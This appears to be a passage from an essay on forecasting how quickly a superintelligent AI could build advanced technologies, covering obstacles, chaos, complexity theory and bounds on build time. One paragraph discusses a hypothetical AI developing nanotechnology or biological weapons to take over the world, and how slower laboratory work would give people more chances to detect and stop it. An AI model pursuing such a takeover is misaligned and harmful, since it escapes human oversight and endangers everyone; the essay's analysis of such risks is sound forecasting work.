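| AI needs money, chips and energy faster than the world can supply them | Income from AI, greater efficiency, more construction |
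| Today's kind of neural network isn't enough | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
| Research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out | More AI researchers, with better ideas |
| AI can't form truly new concepts | Very large groups of AIs, or AI that learns from the physical world |
| Nobody can measure general ability beyond the human level | Tests made by AI, and AI help for human judges |
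| Governments or the public deliberately slow AI down | Economic and political pressure, international competition |

They consider it an open question how much each obstacle matters. Most of the obstacles affect when superintelligence will arrive, so a forecast that begins after its arrival can ignore them. But harder research and a lack of new concepts could also slow whatever a superintelligence tried to build.

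On the first of these problems, Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at the historical rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years. If computing power, adjusted for better software, grows tenfold a year, AI could supply 18 times as many researchers at the same cost after about fifteen months. They note that AI researchers would still have to run experiments, which this calculation leaves out.

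To illustrate the difficulty with new concepts, they imagine training a modern AI model on the usual amount of text, but with only the scientific knowledge people had before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to Einstein's theory of gravity. If AI has this weakness, it might have to form new concepts from its own observations and test them only as fast as physical experiments allow.

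Far too little text survives from before Newton to run this test properly. The weakness might also not matter much for many technologies. Drexler's machines and Dyson swarms depend on laws that physicists already know, so their builders may need new designs and materials more than new physics.

### Systems that nobody can predict

Heninger and Johnson (2023) write for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, they argue that even an AI with unlimited thinking power, if it still had to obey the laws of physics, could not predict a chaotic system for long, because small errors in such a system grow exponentially. For example, weather simulations that run past about ten days are less accurate than a guess based on past weather in the same place.

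AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball* works through a simpler case. Each time a pinball hits one of the round disks on the table, the uncertainty in its position grows about fivefold. After n bounces, an initial error e has become

e × 5ⁿ

An error the size of an atom, about a ten-billionth of a metre, grows to 2.4 centimetres after twelve bounces. That is roughly the size of a disk, so the player can no longer tell which way the ball will go. An error of a tenth of a millimetre gets that large after three or four bounces. Measuring the ball's position a million times more precisely therefore extends the forecast by only eight or nine bounces.

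Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence could often predict averages, such as how many balls end up on the left. But in some chaotic systems, even the averages change unpredictably.

Heninger and Johnson think chaos might make one technology much harder than others. To simulate a whole brain, programmers would want a simplified model of each brain cell. If a cell behaves chaotically, no simplified model may be good enough, and programmers would then have to simulate the cell in far more detail, perhaps down to single proteins. Heninger and Johnson suggest that this could make simulating a brain on an ordinary computer "wildly more difficult", or even impossible. They also say that nobody yet knows how chaotic the brain as a whole is.

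*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that a superintelligence could outsmart humanity even though chaos would limit it. One reader of Heninger and Johnson's post, *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, suggested asking an AI for plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. Another reader, replying to *You can't predict a game of pinball*, argued that the more someone can control what happens, the less they need long-range forecasts. For example, a pinball player can't predict twelve bounces ahead but can hit the ball again whenever it comes back down.

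These are good replies for most engineering. Car engines work even though nobody can predict how the gas will swirl inside them, because their designers found conditions in which the details don't matter. But controlling a chaotic process means measuring and correcting it for as long as it runs. Chaos is therefore not much of a limit on what AI can build, but it is one reason some projects would need physical work that faster thinking could not replace.

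### Easier routes

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the writer Gwern Branwen replies to people who use computer science to argue that AI can't become very powerful. One of them, Ramez Naam, points out that many problems become much harder as they get bigger, so a far more intelligent AI might solve only slightly larger problems than people can.

Branwen's main answer is that a builder rarely needs a perfect solution to the hardest version of a problem. A well-known example is finding the shortest route that visits every city on a list. In the worst case, every known exact method becomes impractically slow as the list grows. Yet people have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible.

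A builder can also make the problem easier. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way, but its owner can paint lines on the floor or stick down barcodes for it to follow. A builder with more computers can also solve larger problems, even without a better method.

This is a convincing reply to the claim that AI must stay weak. It also fits what happened in other fields. CBN's researchers chose a tool whose behaviour was easy to predict instead of waiting for perfect simulations of their molecules. Thinner collectors could save centuries of work on a Dyson swarm. A cleverer builder would probably find many more such shortcuts, so the difficulty that people have experienced or expect is often greater than what that builder would face.

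All technologies could arrive within the same year or two only if each had a short route and the AI found every one. A technology's intrinsic difficulty is the difficulty that remains on the best route to building it, so a cleverer builder can get closer to that minimum but never below it. There is also no reason to expect an AI to save the most time on the hardest technologies. Suppose people would need twenty years to build one machine and twenty-five to build another. An AI might find a six-month route to the first and an eight-year route to the second, which would increase the gap between them from five years to seven and a half.

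Branwen accepts that complexity theory shows neither people nor AIs are omnipotent, but argues that saying more about an AI's limits requires a much more detailed analysis of the tasks, the data and the resources it could get. Denain and Ho ask for something very similar.

### Which decisions depend on the differences

Suppose Cotra is right and everything on her list arrives within two years, with the hardest technology eighteen months after the easiest. Difficulty would still affect when each technology arrives, but it might not affect what anyone should do.

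A company planning a power station to last forty years would want to know whether far cheaper energy will arrive long before the station has paid for itself. A difference of eighteen months would hardly change the answer. A person deciding whether to prepare for AI that does its own research might also make the same choice whichever technology came first.

Most people with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis have only a few years to live, so an eighteen-month delay would determine whether some of them lived to receive a new drug.

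Even a month's delay may matter between rivals, and it matters more the faster their industries grow. If an automated industry doubles every 16 days, as Binder's solar power system might, a country that starts a month late will have little more than a quarter of its rival's capacity. If the industry doubles once a year, the same delay leaves the country only about 6% behind.

Branwen uses chess to show that an AI doesn't have to be enormously better than people to beat them, because a modest advantage can add up. In 2016 the best chess program would have had about a 94% chance of winning a game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, perhaps the strongest human player ever. Its chance of winning a five-game match would have been about 99.8%. This is also a reason not to dismiss a short lead by one country or company in getting a technology.

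Bostrom notes that the effects of new technologies may depend on which comes first. Sometimes the order matters more than the length of the gap between them. If AI produced a new biological weapon six months before a vaccine against it, people would be unprotected for those six months, whereas they might never be in danger if the vaccine came first.

In their Epoch AI essay, Denain and Ho also ask whether AIs could develop nanotechnology or biological weapons to take over the world. An AI that needed three weeks in a laboratory might finish before anyone noticed, while one that needed eighteen months of experiments and deliveries of special equipment would give people far more chances to find out and stop it. Both cases fit within Cotra's forecast, but they would require different precautions.

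### Forecasting what a superintelligence could do

Some people object that nobody can estimate how long a superintelligence would take to build anything. Denain and Ho describe the objection by comparing forecasters to chess beginners trying to predict a grandmaster's moves. A superintelligence might have an odd mixture of strengths and weaknesses, or do things no human would think of.

Denain and Ho reply that forecasters can start with AIs that are easier to imagine. Suppose someone shows that a billion AIs, each at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, could build molecular nanotechnology within three years. A billion much smarter AIs could surely do so too, even if nobody can predict how.

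This argument is sound if the smarter AIs are at least as good at everything the project requires, are as numerous as the less smart ones, and have the same equipment and permission. A system that was brilliant at mathematics but worse at running a laboratory wouldn't qualify. If each of the smarter AIs used a thousand times as much computing power, there might be only a million of them instead of a billion.

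However, this reasoning can set only an upper limit on the time a better AI would need. If forecasters find a three-year route, that limit is three years. If they don't find one, the AIs might still find a route that the forecasters missed. Even a proof that expert-level AIs would need ten years would not show that a superintelligence would need that long.

| What forecasters establish | Time for expert-level AI | Time for superintelligence |
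|---|---|---|
| A route that takes 3 years | At most 3 years | At most 3 years |
| They looked for a 3-year route and found none | Unknown | Unknown |
| Expert-level AI would need at least 10 years | At least 10 years | Unknown |
| Physics makes every route take at least 10 years | At least 10 years | At least 10 years |

Mathematics provided a good example in 2026. In October, according to Noahpinion, Tao thought AI would probably need until 2050 to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude models proved it on 20 November.

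Denain and Ho say that if expert-level AIs probably couldn't build something, people could at least argue about which further abilities would allow AIs to build it, though they don't claim that this result would settle the matter. Having that argument would be useful, but it wouldn't much reassure someone who expects AIs to gain those abilities soon.

A lower limit on build time that holds for every builder has to come from something no builder can change. A beginner at chess can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can be certain that the grandmaster won't checkmate anyone on the first move, because the rules make it impossible. Similarly, we can be certain that a probe won't reach another star sooner than light would, whoever builds it.

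Such limits are often too weak to be useful. Genewein and colleagues point out that even a very advanced computer couldn't play provably perfect chess, because it would have to search too many possible games. This hardly matters, since computers already play extremely well without it. A more useful result would show that a problem has no good approximate solution either, but computer scientists know much less about that. For many problems, trying may be the only way to find out how good an approximation can be.

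Many apparent lower limits also depend on a particular design. The 850 years for taking Mercury apart, for example, applied only to launchers that wasted a lot of energy as heat. Forecasters can still use such a figure if they state its assumptions, because others can then look for a design that avoids them.

A failed search for a quick route to a technology is still some evidence that none exists, and a more thorough search gives stronger evidence. Suppose a forecaster starts by thinking there is a 50% chance that a quick route exists. If people would have had a 90% chance of finding it if it existed, their failure lowers the forecaster's estimate to 9%. If they would have had only a 5% chance, the estimate falls only to 49%.

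People have looked for an easier way to build nuclear weapons for eighty years, which is closer to a thorough search. Hardly anyone has looked for the fastest route that very capable AI could take to nanotechnology or Dyson swarms, so the lack of a published route is only weak evidence that none exists.
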